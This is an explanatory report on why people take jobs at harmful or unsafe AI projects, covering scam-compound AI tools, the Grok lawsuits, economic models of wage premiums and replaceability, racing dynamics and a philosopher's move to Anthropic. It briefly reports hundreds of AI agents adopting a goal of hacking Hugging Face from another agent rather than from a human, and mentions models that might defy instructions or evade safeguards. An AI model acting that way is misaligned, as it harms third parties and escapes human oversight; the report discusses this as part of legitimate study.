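# Why people join harmful or unsafe AI projects, and what changes who joins

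## What counts as a harmful or unsafe AI project, and who is recruited

A harmful or unsafe artificial intelligence (AI) project is one whose systems cause serious harm or carry a serious risk of it. The people recruited to such projects range from research scientists to office managers, and include members of the public who lend a home computer. Labour economists treat this recruitment as a matter of pay and conscience, and historians know it from the physicists and biologists who had to decide whether to work on weapons. It has become a practical question in AI because the people who think some of this work is dangerous are often the ones with the skills to do it.

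The word "harmful" covers three situations. A project may exist in order to do harm. It may have an ordinary purpose but do harm because the people running it take too little care. Or informed people may disagree about whether it does more harm than good. The three need separate treatment because an argument for refusing to work on a fraud tool does not necessarily apply to a company whose products many people find useful.

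### Projects harmful by purpose

Fraud is a clear present-day example. In a romance-baiting scam, a stranger befriends the victim by text message, builds a friendship or romance over weeks, and then steers the victim into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Crime syndicates run many of these scams from compounds in Southeast Asia. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 145 insiders and describes software teams within the syndicates, including AI specialists. These teams build deepfakes (synthetic video or audio that imitates a person) and translation systems based on large language models, the text-producing programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

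Outside firms also sell to the compounds. 404 Media's *‘HELLO BOSS’* covers Haotian AI, software that replaces a caller's face with someone else's during a live video call, which its sellers market to scammers. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit networks, examined two more products with the Associated Press. KT Smart Translation includes a role-playing chatbot that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4, and the 007TG suite includes a tool that monitors and analyses the behaviour of the scammers' own workers. The sellers advertised on the messaging service Telegram and took payment in cryptocurrency, and C4ADS judged that criminals were their likely market.

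Purpose is harder to assign further up the supply chain. FOX 5 Atlanta's *How US tech is being used globally to scam Americans of billions*, which recounts the Associated Press investigation, reports that developers made such software mainly with ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. The AP found no evidence that the American technology companies were themselves acting illegally, though the abuse raised questions about how often they enforce their terms of service. The label "harmful by purpose" applies to a project, meaning a group of people organised around a product and its intended use, rather than to a technique. A programmer who writes face-swapping software for sale to scammers therefore works on a project that is harmful by purpose, while a researcher who helped train GPT-4 does not, or at least not for that reason, even though the scammers also depend on the researcher's work.

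### Projects harmful by carelessness

On 23 November 2026 the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued several of Elon Musk's companies over Grok, a chatbot that can generate and edit images (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, Associated Press). They allege that the companies designed and launched Grok without proper safeguards, and that this led to a proliferation of child sexual abuse material and other intimate images of people who had not consented. SpaceX Super Intelligence, the subsidiary that makes Grok, called such material abhorrent and said it had promptly tightened its protections after "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool.

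If the company's account is right, this was carelessness, or perhaps only bad luck followed by a repair. The states allege something worse. The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) describes their claim that Musk led a decision to build a strategy on sexual content, in order to set Grok apart from its rivals and make money. In the Virginia complaint's words, weak safeguards "were not a failure but a feature". Even if that is true, the companies' aim was users and revenue, and the abuse images were a resulting harm to other people, so the case belongs here rather than with the scam compounds. The distinction is small, though, because an employer that knows about a harm, could easily prevent it and chooses not to is close to one that intends it.

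Recruits can usually work out what a fraud-software firm's product is for, but they may have no way to see from outside that a project is careless. They may find out only after moving house for the job.

### Projects whose balance of harm and benefit is disputed

This report is mainly about frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

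Critics who call these companies harmful mostly worry about what their systems may become. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. He said the laboratories were "gambling with our lives", and PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports his complaint that the company and its competitors were not acting responsibly. He particularly feared recursive self-improvement, which SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) describes as a hypothetical future AI's ability to improve its own capabilities automatically.

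In *Math for AI Safety* (2026), the mathematician Lionel Levine describes a slower danger. He argues that competition pushes people to hand decisions to systems they do not understand, because those who hold back lose out to those who delegate. Companies, states and armies stay roughly in line with human interests partly because humans staff them. Once AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) do most of that work, these institutions may drift from those interests. Levine also points to an event in July 2026, when hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, after getting it from another AI agent rather than a human.

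People reject the label on several grounds. Some argue that the same models help people write software, do research and deal with everyday problems, while the worst outcomes remain forecasts. Others hold that responsibility lies with whoever misuses a tool or feeds it bad data. In *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a study of how people make sense of AI, many interviewees favoured unfettered development and regarded morality either as a solved problem or as no part of a technologist's job. Some presented AI as a remedy for harm that humans do, while others wanted regulators to curtail harmful applications. Other people, including many at the companies, accept that the technology is dangerous but draw the opposite conclusion from Coxon's, because they expect somebody to build it anyway and would rather careful developers got there first.

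Some of the disagreement is about which harms count. In *Whose Safety?* (2026), Silva and Serena Oduro object that companies' published safety frameworks concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most of those frameworks set no threshold for racial discrimination, which Silva regards as a catastrophe already under way. A reader who accepts this may judge a company harmful while thinking Coxon's fears far-fetched. One interviewee in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, whom the study calls Edward, complained instead that the industry was wasting talented people on work that nobody would care about in five years, such as making customer-service chatbots a few seconds faster.

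Not everyone will accept "disputed" as a description. Supporters of an outright ban think the harm is plain. They have some political weight, since Levine notes that by September 2026 a member had introduced a bill in the UK House of Commons to ban superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). An engineer who sees an ordinary technology company will think the word concedes too much. Here it means only that people who know the subject disagree.

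The answer may also differ from job to job within one company. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice to people who want to do good with their work, sums up its position as "it's complicated". It advises in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* that such a job may be the most useful thing some readers could do, but that some of these roles might be extremely harmful. The original article was published in June 2023, and 80,000 Hours and Koehler (2024) explained that the events of the following year had made them more concerned about such work, though they still thought it made sense for some people.

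### Who is recruited

All of these projects need people besides scientists. Researchers devise and test new methods. Engineers write the software that trains a model, keep large numbers of processors running and turn the trained model into a product. Support staff handle hiring, accounts, legal work and management. Paid data workers label images or rate a chatbot's answers, often for a contractor. Some members of the public contribute without pay, by lending their computers' idle time to a training run or donating recordings and conversations.

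Criminal projects have much the same departments. Gressel and colleagues mapped a division of about 300 people in a Myanmar scam operation and checked the staffing figures with people from its human resources department. About 87% of the staff used scripts to contact victims and build their trust. The other 13% handled management, the final extraction of money, laundering and the technical infrastructure.

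Syndicates had obtained many of those conversation workers through trafficking or deceptive job offers, and enforced quotas with threats of violence, so it would be wrong to ask what attracted them to the work. Other recruits also differ in how much choice they have. A senior researcher with offers from several companies can compare them and read what critics have written. A data worker may not know whose model the labels are for, and a volunteer may know only what is on the project's web page. Explanations that fit the researcher, such as belief in the mission or shares in the company, may not apply to the others.

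### Capabilities research, safety research and field-building

Capabilities research is work whose main effect is to make AI systems able to do more. An example is Coxon's job on Anthropic's pretraining team. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. Safety research is work whose main aim is to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. Levine divides that aim into three properties. A *legible* system is one whose inner workings researchers can understand. A *steerable* system changes its behaviour predictably when developers or users intervene. A *cooperative* system interacts with people and other AI systems in ways that turn out well for humanity.

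The same work can be both capabilities research and safety research, because the first is defined by its effect and the second by its aim. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is an example. People compare pairs of answers from a model, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the first model is then trained to give answers that the second scores highly. Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind helped develop the method to make AI systems do what people want. It also made chatbots far more pleasant to use, which helped create the market that now pays for larger models. Work on steerability is hard to classify for the same reason, since a model that reliably follows instructions is easier both to control and to sell.

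Any count of how many people do which kind of work depends on how each kind is defined. Silva used language models to sort 69,290 conference papers by title and abstract, giving each exactly one main class: AI safety, AI ethics, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. A paper on human feedback therefore had to go in just one of these. Silva says the definitions were the main design decision, because the models did not learn from the papers what safety is. Anyone who counts "safety researchers" at a company also has to decide which work is safety work, whether or not they say so.

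Field-building means efforts to bring people into a line of research, through fellowships, courses, grants or career advice. Levine's survey is also field-building, since its stated purpose is to recruit mathematicians to work on AI safety. It is arranged by branch of mathematics so that readers can find their own, and each section ends with at least one unsolved problem meant for mathematicians new to AI safety.

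### Two questions, and the evidence that bears on them

Why does a person join? And does it change what gets built if that person does not?

The second question is about counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the person or programme. Suppose a woman clears the snow from her elderly neighbour's path at eight in the morning, and the neighbour's son had planned to do it at ten. Her counterfactual effect is two hours of clear path, plus whatever the son does with the time she saved him. That could make almost no difference, or it could prevent a broken hip if the neighbour goes out at nine. If the son had been abroad, the same work would have made much more difference.

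The same question arises when an engineer turns down a job at a frontier AI company. The company may hire someone else, and then the effect of the refusal depends on how much later or less well that person does the work (usually called the engineer's replaceability), and on what each of them would otherwise have done. The question also applies to beneficial programs. A fellowship whose graduates all go into safety research has changed little if they would have done so anyway.

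A person who joins a project may make a large difference or none, whether they join for excellent reasons or for the money. Motives still matter even where one person's refusal would not, because a law, a pay rise or a professional norm affects thousands of people at once, and an employer cannot replace all of them as easily as it replaces one.

*Pay and Beyond* (2025) uses job adverts to study whether firms offer benefits such as parental leave and remote work to attract AI talent. Adverts show what employers were willing to promise, but not who applied or why. Interviews can reveal people's reasons, but they depend on who is available to talk. Gressel and colleagues found their insiders through charities, survivor networks and established contacts, and spoke only to people who were physically safe. Of the 145 insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them trafficking survivors, and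 AI specialists were only some of the other 30. This sample is useful for studying how a scam compound works, but it is a poor basis for estimating why programmers take jobs there.

| Kind of evidence | What it measures | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Economic theory | What pay and staffing would follow if workers and employers behaved as a model assumes | The conclusions are only as good as the assumptions |
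| Argument | Whether a conclusion follows from its premises | Premises about the future are hard to check |
| Experiments | How choices change when a researcher varies one condition, such as pay | Small stakes and artificial tasks |
| Surveys | What people say they believe, want or would do | Stated intentions differ from conduct, and those who reply may be unusual |
| Labour-market records | Adverts, salaries and moves between employers | They show moves without motives |
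| Staff accounts | What insiders saw, and the reasons they give | Few people speak, and those who do may be justifying themselves |
| Historical record | What scientists and employers did in earlier disputes | Few cases, all unlike AI in some respect |
| Follow-up studies of programmes | Where participants work afterwards | Often no comparison group, so the counterfactual effect stays unknown |

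## Economic models of pay, sorting and refusal

Most people will do dull, dirty or dangerous work if it pays enough more than their alternatives, and economists extend the same reasoning to work that people think is wrong. Adam Smith used it in 1776 to explain the high pay of actors and opera singers, whose professions the public thought disreputable. He expected their pay to fall if public opinion changed, because more people would apply.

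### The wage for work that people think wrong

Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, turn Smith's idea into a small model. A worker accepts a job if

w − c − (a × m) ≥ u

Here w is the wage, c is the cost of effort, a is the worker's personal aversion to immoral work, m is how immoral people perceive the job to be, and u is the value of the worker's best alternative. Because the moral cost is the product of a and m, a worker with no aversion needs no extra pay to take a job that people consider very immoral, and no worker needs extra pay on moral grounds when m = 0.

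The lowest wage a worker will accept is therefore u + c + (a × m). Suppose five equally skilled candidates each have an outside option (u) worth 200, in thousands of dollars a year, and need no extra pay for the effort (c = 0). The job's immorality (m) is 1, and the candidates differ only in their aversion to it (a).

| Candidate's aversion | Lowest acceptable wage | Response to an offer of 300 |
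|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | Accepts, and is 100 better off |
| 50 | 250 | Accepts, and is 50 better off |
| 100 | 300 | Just accepts |
| 200 | 400 | Refuses |
| 400 | 600 | Refuses |

An employer that needs three people and pays them all the same must offer 300, since only two would accept 299. A morally neutral job with the same effort would pay 200, so the immorality premium, the extra pay the employer must offer because workers object to the job, is 100. If the job's immorality doubled to 2, the third candidate would require 400 and the premium would double to 200. The model therefore predicts that the premium rises with the job's immorality. It also predicts sorting, in which the three people who mind least take the job and the two who mind most work elsewhere. Schneider and colleagues found support for both predictions in Swiss wage records and laboratory labour markets.

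The size of the premium depends on how averse the last person the employer needs is to the job, and the strongest objectors have no effect on it. If the aversions were 0, 0, 1, 200 and 400, the wage would fall to 201, even though two of the five candidates would still find the job abhorrent. A small premium is therefore weak evidence that people approve of the work, because the employer may just be able to fill its posts with people who do not mind it.

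Sorting also limits reform from within, because the people willing to make a job less harmful can be the ones who turn it down. Schneider and colleagues extend the model so that an employee can pay a personal cost to reduce the job's harm. If an employee in the example can halve the job's immorality at a cost of 50, the candidates with aversions of 200 and 400 would do so if they joined. But their lowest acceptable wages fall only to 350 and 450, so they still stay out at a wage of 300. The candidates with aversions of 0 and 50 take the job and leave the harm as it is. The third candidate, with an aversion of 100, is indifferent both to joining and to reducing the harm.

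This result depends on what kind of objection people have. In the model, workers dislike taking part in immoral work, whatever difference their participation makes. Somebody who cares only about consequences might instead join a tobacco company to design a less harmful product, and Schneider and colleagues accept that enough such people could produce a wage discount and draw conscientious workers in. Their model rules this out by assuming that nobody has an aversion below zero. That assumption suits a fraud compound much better than a frontier AI company, because some applicants to the AI company believe that its work is good or that their own presence would make it safer. By the same arithmetic, an applicant who values the mission at 100 a year would accept a wage as low as 100, and a company with enough such applicants could pay less than an ordinary software firm.

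The model also assumes that jobs differ only in immorality and workers only in their aversion to it. In real labour markets, a disreputable job may pay more because it is insecure or needs rarer skills, so high pay at AI companies is not by itself proof that they pay extra to overcome moral aversion. Other differences between workers also weaken the sorting by aversion. If the candidate with no aversion has a rival offer worth 450, the employer hires the three people with aversions of 50, 100 and 200, at a wage of 400.

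### What one refusal removes

People often justify taking a harmful job by saying that someone else would do it anyway. The philosopher MacAskill (2013) applies this argument to an engineer at a petrochemical company in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*. If the engineer turned the job down, a replacement would probably cause about the same carbon dioxide emissions, so taking the job adds little to the harm.

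Suppose that, among the five candidates, the person with an aversion of 100 refuses to join at any wage. To keep three staff, the employer must now attract the person with an aversion of 200, which takes an offer of 400. Headcount stays at three, but the wage bill rises from 900 to 1,200. If the employer will pay no more than 350 for a third worker, it leaves the post empty, and the refusal removes one job. The effect of a refusal therefore depends on how readily other people come forward when pay rises and how readily the employer gives up posts when they cost more.

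Economists measure both responses with elasticities. The elasticity of supply, e_s, is the percentage by which the number of willing workers grows when the wage rises by 1%. The elasticity of demand, e_d, is the percentage by which the number of workers that employers want shrinks (its sign is negative, but only its size matters here). Now let one worker out of L withdraw. Employers are one person short, so the wage rises by some small fraction, g. This draws in e_s × L × g other workers and leads employers to give up e_d × L × g posts. Together the two must close the gap of one:

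(e_s × L × g) + (e_d × L × g) = 1

So L × g equals 1/(e_d + e_s), and the number of posts that employers give up is

e_d / (e_d + e_s)

With e_d = 0.5 and e_s = 1.5, each refusal shrinks the industry by an average of 0.25 workers. Four refusals would therefore leave it one person smaller on average, with replacements filling the other three places. If e_s is only 0.1, because hardly anyone else can or will do the work, the reduction per refusal is 0.83 workers, and most refusals remove a job. The reduction is always between zero and one worker per refusal.

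In an industry of a thousand people, the first pair of numbers implies a pay rise of 0.05%, and employers don't adjust salaries that finely. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (2014) answers that most small changes in the labour supply have no effect, but occasionally one leads an employer to create or cut a job. If a thousand extra workers would change employment by several hundred jobs, each has on average a thousandth of that effect, even though nobody can tell whose decision made the difference.

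Finding the right elasticities is harder. Among the estimates that 80,000 Hours collected, one economist put the supply elasticity of nurses to a single hospital between 1.3 and 3.8, and later researchers put it at 0.1. With e_d at 0.5, those figures mean that a refusal removes anywhere from 0.12 to 0.83 of a job. Since economists disagree this much about nurses, a precise number for machine-learning researchers is unlikely. It is easier to tell which conditions raise or lower the effect. A refusal probably removes less than half a job where skills transfer easily between industries, as in banking or consultancy, because other workers can move in, but it removes more where few people have the skills. A shortage of AI specialists may therefore make a refusal more effective this year than in five years' time, when students attracted by the salaries have finished their degrees.

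The formula also assumes that pay adjusts until the number of willing workers matches the number of posts. If a company has a fixed number of posts and a queue of adequate applicants, it will fill the post anyway, so a refusal barely reduces its staff. At the other extreme, Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, points to firms such as the trading company Jane Street, which hire every sufficiently good applicant they can find. Such a firm would have hired the next good applicant anyway, so nobody replaces the person who refuses, and the refusal reduces its staff by close to one person. Frontier AI companies may have both a queue for junior posts and a permanent search for the few people who can lead a large training run.

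The effect of refusing also depends on where the refuser goes. Turning down one frontier AI company to join another may hurt the first, but it leaves the industry the same size. The replacement may also leave a useful job elsewhere to take the post, a downside of refusing that the formula omits.

80,000 Hours, which had helped to popularise the replaceability argument, partly withdrew it a year later in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015). It apologised for sometimes presenting a misleadingly simple version, in which a worker's direct effect was typically close to zero. It also pointed out that employers may fail to find anyone else at the same salary, and that the first choice is often much better than the second. Even if replacement cancels half of a large harm, the other half is still large. This seems right, and it agrees with the formula,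 which gives zero only if employers will fill every post at any price or the supply of other workers is unlimited.

### Lost staff and lost research

If a company has a 75% chance of replacing someone who refuses a job, it loses a quarter of a worker on average, but the expected loss of research may be larger or smaller than a quarter of that person's output. The remaining staff may work longer hours, and the replacement may be better or worse than the person who refused. If the refuser would have produced 100 units of research a year and a replacement would produce 80, the expected loss is 100 − (0.75 × 80), or 40 units a year.

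AI agents that can do the same work reduce this loss further. If the company can hand half of the missing work to agents at little extra cost, the loss falls to 20 units. If agents can do nine-tenths of it, the loss falls to 4. But agents could increase the effect of refusal on headcount, because an employer with a good substitute has less reason to raise salaries and cuts posts more readily. If e_d rises from 0.5 to 3 while e_s stays at 1.5, a refusal removes 0.67 of a job instead of 0.25. Measuring the power of refusal by headcount would therefore make it seem to have grown, even if the research continued almost undisturbed.

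The companies' own figures suggest that AI already does a good deal of this work. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August its agents were running for 3.1 standard workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. The company also reported reaching its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In September, Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported that Anthropic's model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work, by the company's own measure. Yang (杨), in *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现*, explains for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn that "leads" means a person gives high-level instructions and supervises while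 the AI does most of the work. The share had been under 1% in February, and Claude did none of the measured work with full autonomy.

AI agents still perform unevenly. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) summarises OpenAI's November figures, in which agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). In OpenAI's earlier figures, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote.

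An hour of agent time is not equivalent to an hour of a researcher's time, and faster coding may not speed up research by the same amount. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic's August risk report described the company's research as significantly faster with AI but not yet twice as fast. One reason is that people still have to check the results. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review had become the constraint at Anthropic. It refers to Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a process that aren't sped up limit the overall gain. If a project needs eight weeks of coding and two of review, instant coding shortens it from ten weeks to two.

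AI agents change which refusals matter. A company can probably spare an engineer who writes routine experimental code more easily than it could a year ago. Someone who chooses the experiments or spots subtle errors in the results may be harder to replace, since several agents now depend on that person's judgement. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If it succeeds and has enough computing power to run many copies, even these refusals may reduce its research output only slightly, whatever the elasticities of human labour.

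### Why the most optimistic people join

In the wage model everyone faces the same m, and people differ in how much they care. People may instead care equally about doing good but differ in how dangerous they think the project is. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses situations of this kind, in which any one member of a group can take a step that affects everyone.

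In their model each person wants to act only if the step would do more good than harm. Nobody knows its true value, so each relies on an estimate that contains a random error. If the true value is negative and each of N people has a probability p of wrongly judging it positive, the probability that at least one of them acts is

1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose a dangerous project needs one specialist and there are 20 suitable candidates, each with a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If they judge independently, the chance that all 20 decline is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so the chance that at least one joins is about 88%. This can happen without anyone being greedy or biased, because the project recruits whoever has made the largest error in its favour.

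Auctions have the same structure. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) explains that the winner of an auction may have paid too much, because the winner is the person whose estimate of the item was highest. A careful bidder therefore bids less than the item seems to be worth. A careful recruit can reason in the same way that if they are the only one of twenty able people who thinks a project is safe, they have probably missed something.

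The 88% depends on the 20 people making independent errors and on the project needing only one of them. If all 20 read the same reassuring article and believed it, they would be right or wrong together, and the chance of a wrong decision would fall towards 10%. If the project needs three specialists out of the 20, the chance that at least three misjudge it is about 32%. Large companies need many more than three people, but they recruit from a far larger pool. With 100 candidates, the chance that at least three misjudge the project is over 99%.

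Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should become less ready to act alone. They could share their evidence, hold a vote and abide by it, or set themselves a stricter standard. In one version of the model, each member of a group of four should act only if the apparent benefit exceeds zero by one standard deviation of the error. The essay *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* adds that agents who allow for their own fallibility can avoid most of the curse, so it is not a general defect of acting alone. That is true of the model, but it asks a lot of someone who has only days to decide on a job offer.

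Others object that dissenters have done a great deal of good. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that excessive deference to authority may have offset the unilateralist's curse in the past. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends unilateral action more generally.

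The curse can also stop a good project. If a step needs everyone's cooperation, the most pessimistic member decides whether it happens. A useful project that depends on one irreplaceable engineer could fail because that engineer wrongly thinks it is dangerous.

### Why careful people enter a race

Some people who think the technology is dangerous still join because they want careful developers to build it first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a contest between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a number µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's system then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

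A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e = 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e = 1, it sees a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster.

Consider the case where no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and each extra win is worth s × e to it. The cut also makes its system more dangerous in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. In equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing its own choice alone, these two effects balance:

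s = µ / (e × n)

If the right-hand side is 1 or more, the teams choose complete safety. With µ = 1, full enmity and two teams, s is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take no risks, and five teams face a 60% chance of disaster.

Teams' knowledge of capabilities can increase the risk. With two teams, full enmity and µ = 1, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if the teams learn their own capabilities (private knowledge), and it is also 67% if they learn each other's (public knowledge). This counts against the hope that openness will make a race safer, though at low enmity either private or public knowledge can be the riskier of the two.

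The model fixes the number of teams in advance, so it does not directly explain why anyone joins, but its payoffs suggest a reason. Once rivals are racing, staying out may only make a rival more likely to win, and a careful person may think that more dangerous than a win by a careful team. Suppose the careful team would run a 10% risk of disaster if it won and its rival a 50% risk, and that a new recruit would raise the careful team's chance of winning from 40% to 50%. The overall risk would fall from 34% to 30%, so joining seems responsible. But if the rival responds to losing ground by cutting corners until its own risk is 60%, the overall risk becomes 35%, slightly higher than if the recruit had stayed out. Whether a careful person should join therefore depends partly on how competitors respond, which is hard for a recruit to predict.

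Many people in the industry describe their situation this way. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international way to slow development, and that signatories said competitive pressure kept any company from slowing down alone. Anthropic has also argued that a pause by one company would only change who leads.

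That conclusion depends on the model's assumptions that there is one finish line, that crossing it first wins a decisive prize, and that precautions always slow a team down. If several companies can share the market, or if customers and governments punish unsafe products, a team loses less by slowing down. The model also leaves out agreements to stop, although Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could build trust, merge or negotiate their way out of the equilibrium. A recruit who joins because they believe the race is unstoppable is assuming that such efforts will fail, and each careful person who joins for this reason adds a capable participant to the race.

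## Arguments for and against joining a frontier AI company

People who think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe disagree about whether to work at the companies building it. Some think a safety job at such a company is the most useful work they could do, while others think taking almost any job there is seriously wrong. Much of the argument is about what one more employee would change.

### What a worried person could gain by joining

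Access is the most practical reason to join. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, written by a researcher about to start on a frontier company's safety team, lists two main benefits. Some safety experiments need the strongest models, including unreleased ones, or a great deal of computing power. Findings can also get into products more directly. An outside researcher has to hope that people at the company read the work, think it good enough to change their plans, and use it. Inside the company, some manager has the job of making the case for using it. This matters more if dangerous systems are only a few years away, because outside ideas then have less time to spread.

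The same researcher points out that most of the promising lines of safety research began outside the companies, which adopted them later. The non-profit Redwood Research, for example, pioneered AI control, the design of safeguards meant to hold even if a model tries to get round them. Access is therefore a good reason to join for someone who wants to test a safeguard on the newest model, but a poor one for someone with an untried theory.

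It is less certain that employees can influence a company from within. 80,000 Hours thinks they can become part of its "conscience", but advises readers not to make this a big reason for taking a job. Staff do have power when they act together. In 2023, OpenAI employees helped restore the chief executive, Sam Altman, by threatening to leave after the board dismissed him. But several senior safety staff resigned the following spring over what they saw as a lack of support.

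*What should you do next?* (80,000 Hours, 2026) tells staff at frontier companies that they have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon". It gives three examples from OpenAI. In one, current employees raised concerns about the company's political activities and got clarifications and commitments. The other two are about people who left, one of whom is now chief technology officer of the UK government's AI Security Institute. Some of the influence people gain from these jobs may therefore depend on leaving them.

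A job at a frontier company also brings skills, contacts and money, which may help a person do more good later. 80,000 Hours calls the skills and contacts "career capital". Its co-founder Ben Todd said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever* (2026) that career capital becomes somewhat less valuable as powerful AI gets closer, because people have less time to use it. But a person who spends a year becoming 20% more productive makes up for the lost year in four or five years, and Todd thinks everyone should plan at least that far ahead. A commenter on *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* thought the main reason to take these jobs was money and status, and that people should recognize this.

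The remaining argument for joining is that a careful company should lead the race. 80,000 Hours suggests that such a company could set standards for others, warn credibly of danger in its own systems and lobby for useful laws. In 2023 Anthropic adopted a "responsible scaling policy", which ties its precautions to how capable its models are, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind created similar frameworks over the following year. 80,000 Hours thinks Anthropic influenced them, which is plausible, though all three companies faced similar public pressure. The argument also cannot justify joining every company, because if employees of three rivals each believe that theirs is the most careful, at least two groups are wrong.

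### Carlsmith's decision

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith moved to Anthropic in November 2025 from Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he gave AI a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future. He thought that Anthropic had a serious chance of causing the disaster or playing an important part in it, and that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk. He also thought that no developer had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. The best plan he knew of relied on luck, or on getting AI systems to solve the problem in time.

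Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic because he thought it might be the best way for him to help, and because he wanted to see first-hand an industry he had written about for years from a distance. His job was to work on Claude's constitution, which describes the character and behaviour the company wants the model to have. He still does this work, according to Forethought's short biography, *Joe Carlsmith*.

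One objection to this job in particular is that a better constitution may do little about the main danger, because it is easy to tell a model not to take over the world but hard to get it to obey. Carlsmith has some sympathy with this objection, but he replies that a model could also cause a catastrophe by following flawed instructions exactly, and that many cases fall between obedience and defiance. The constitution also affects other risks, such as misuse by people seeking power. These are good reasons for somebody to do the work, but they don't show that it matters more than research on obedience.

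### Six general objections and his replies

One argument against joining is that the company does more harm than good. Frontier companies intensify the AI race and may eventually build something catastrophic, so perhaps nobody should work for one. Carlsmith tentatively believes that Anthropic does more good than harm, because it can study frontier models and publish the results, demonstrate frightening behaviour in those models, and support regulation. He also feels worse about the world when he imagines it without Anthropic.

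He concedes that this comparison depends on what Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing. If many of them would be at non-profits or government institutes, the world without Anthropic looks better. He is also wary of any argument that relies on the company doing the right thing even when that would cripple its business. That leaves mainly the good actions it can afford, and it is a matter of judgement whether these outweigh its contribution to the race. He says he is less sure than he would like.

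His second reply is that taking a job can be right even if the employer does net harm. By default, a new employee strengthens whatever the organisation is already doing, so joining a harmful one does harm. But a particular job may reduce the harm overall. Suppose that without a certain security engineer, a company would add 100 units of risk to the world. The engineer makes its models harder to steal, which removes 2 units, and helps the company grow, which adds half a unit. The total falls to 98.5, so the engineer has done good even if the company ought to close.

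This reasoning is sound, but it doesn't cover every safety job. A safety officer at a dangerous mine may save lives even if the mine ought to shut. But if the mine can operate only because it has a safety officer, that person may also be keeping it open. Critics of "safetywashing" think much safety work at AI companies has the same effect, because it reassures customers, regulators and recruits while the company builds larger models. Carlsmith's evidence is his strong impression that certain safety researchers he knows are right to work where they do. He may well be right about them, but outsiders can't easily check.

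Carlsmith also considers whether people should choose as if they were setting a policy for everyone in their position. Even if one safety researcher does good by joining a company, several hundred doing so may give the company its good reputation. In response to the related argument that Anthropic should leave the race because it would want all developers to do so, Carlsmith points out that some would continue regardless. That is a fair reason to doubt that abstention alone would end the race, but it might still slow the race down.

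**People can promote restraint better from outside.** A company has strong incentives to resist limits on its own work, so people who want such limits might do better elsewhere. Carlsmith supports a global halt to developing superintelligence until researchers understand far better how to build it safely. He replies that a halt would buy time for safety research, which somebody still has to do, and that a company can promote restraint by sharing evidence of danger. This is a good answer to the claim that everyone should work on restraint from outside, but it is less convincing about his own case. One commenter thought Carlsmith could achieve more as a lobbyist or diplomat working for an international treaty. Carlsmith says much of his uncertainty is about what else he could be doing, but he chose not to explain his thinking on that.

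**Anthropic already employs too many of the people who worry about AI risk.** Concentrating them at one company may encourage group-think and make them reluctant to criticise it. It also leaves the field exposed if the company goes wrong. Carlsmith accepts these drawbacks because he thinks Anthropic is a better place for his particular work. He doesn't rebut the objection, and it still counts against joining for anyone who could do equally good work elsewhere.

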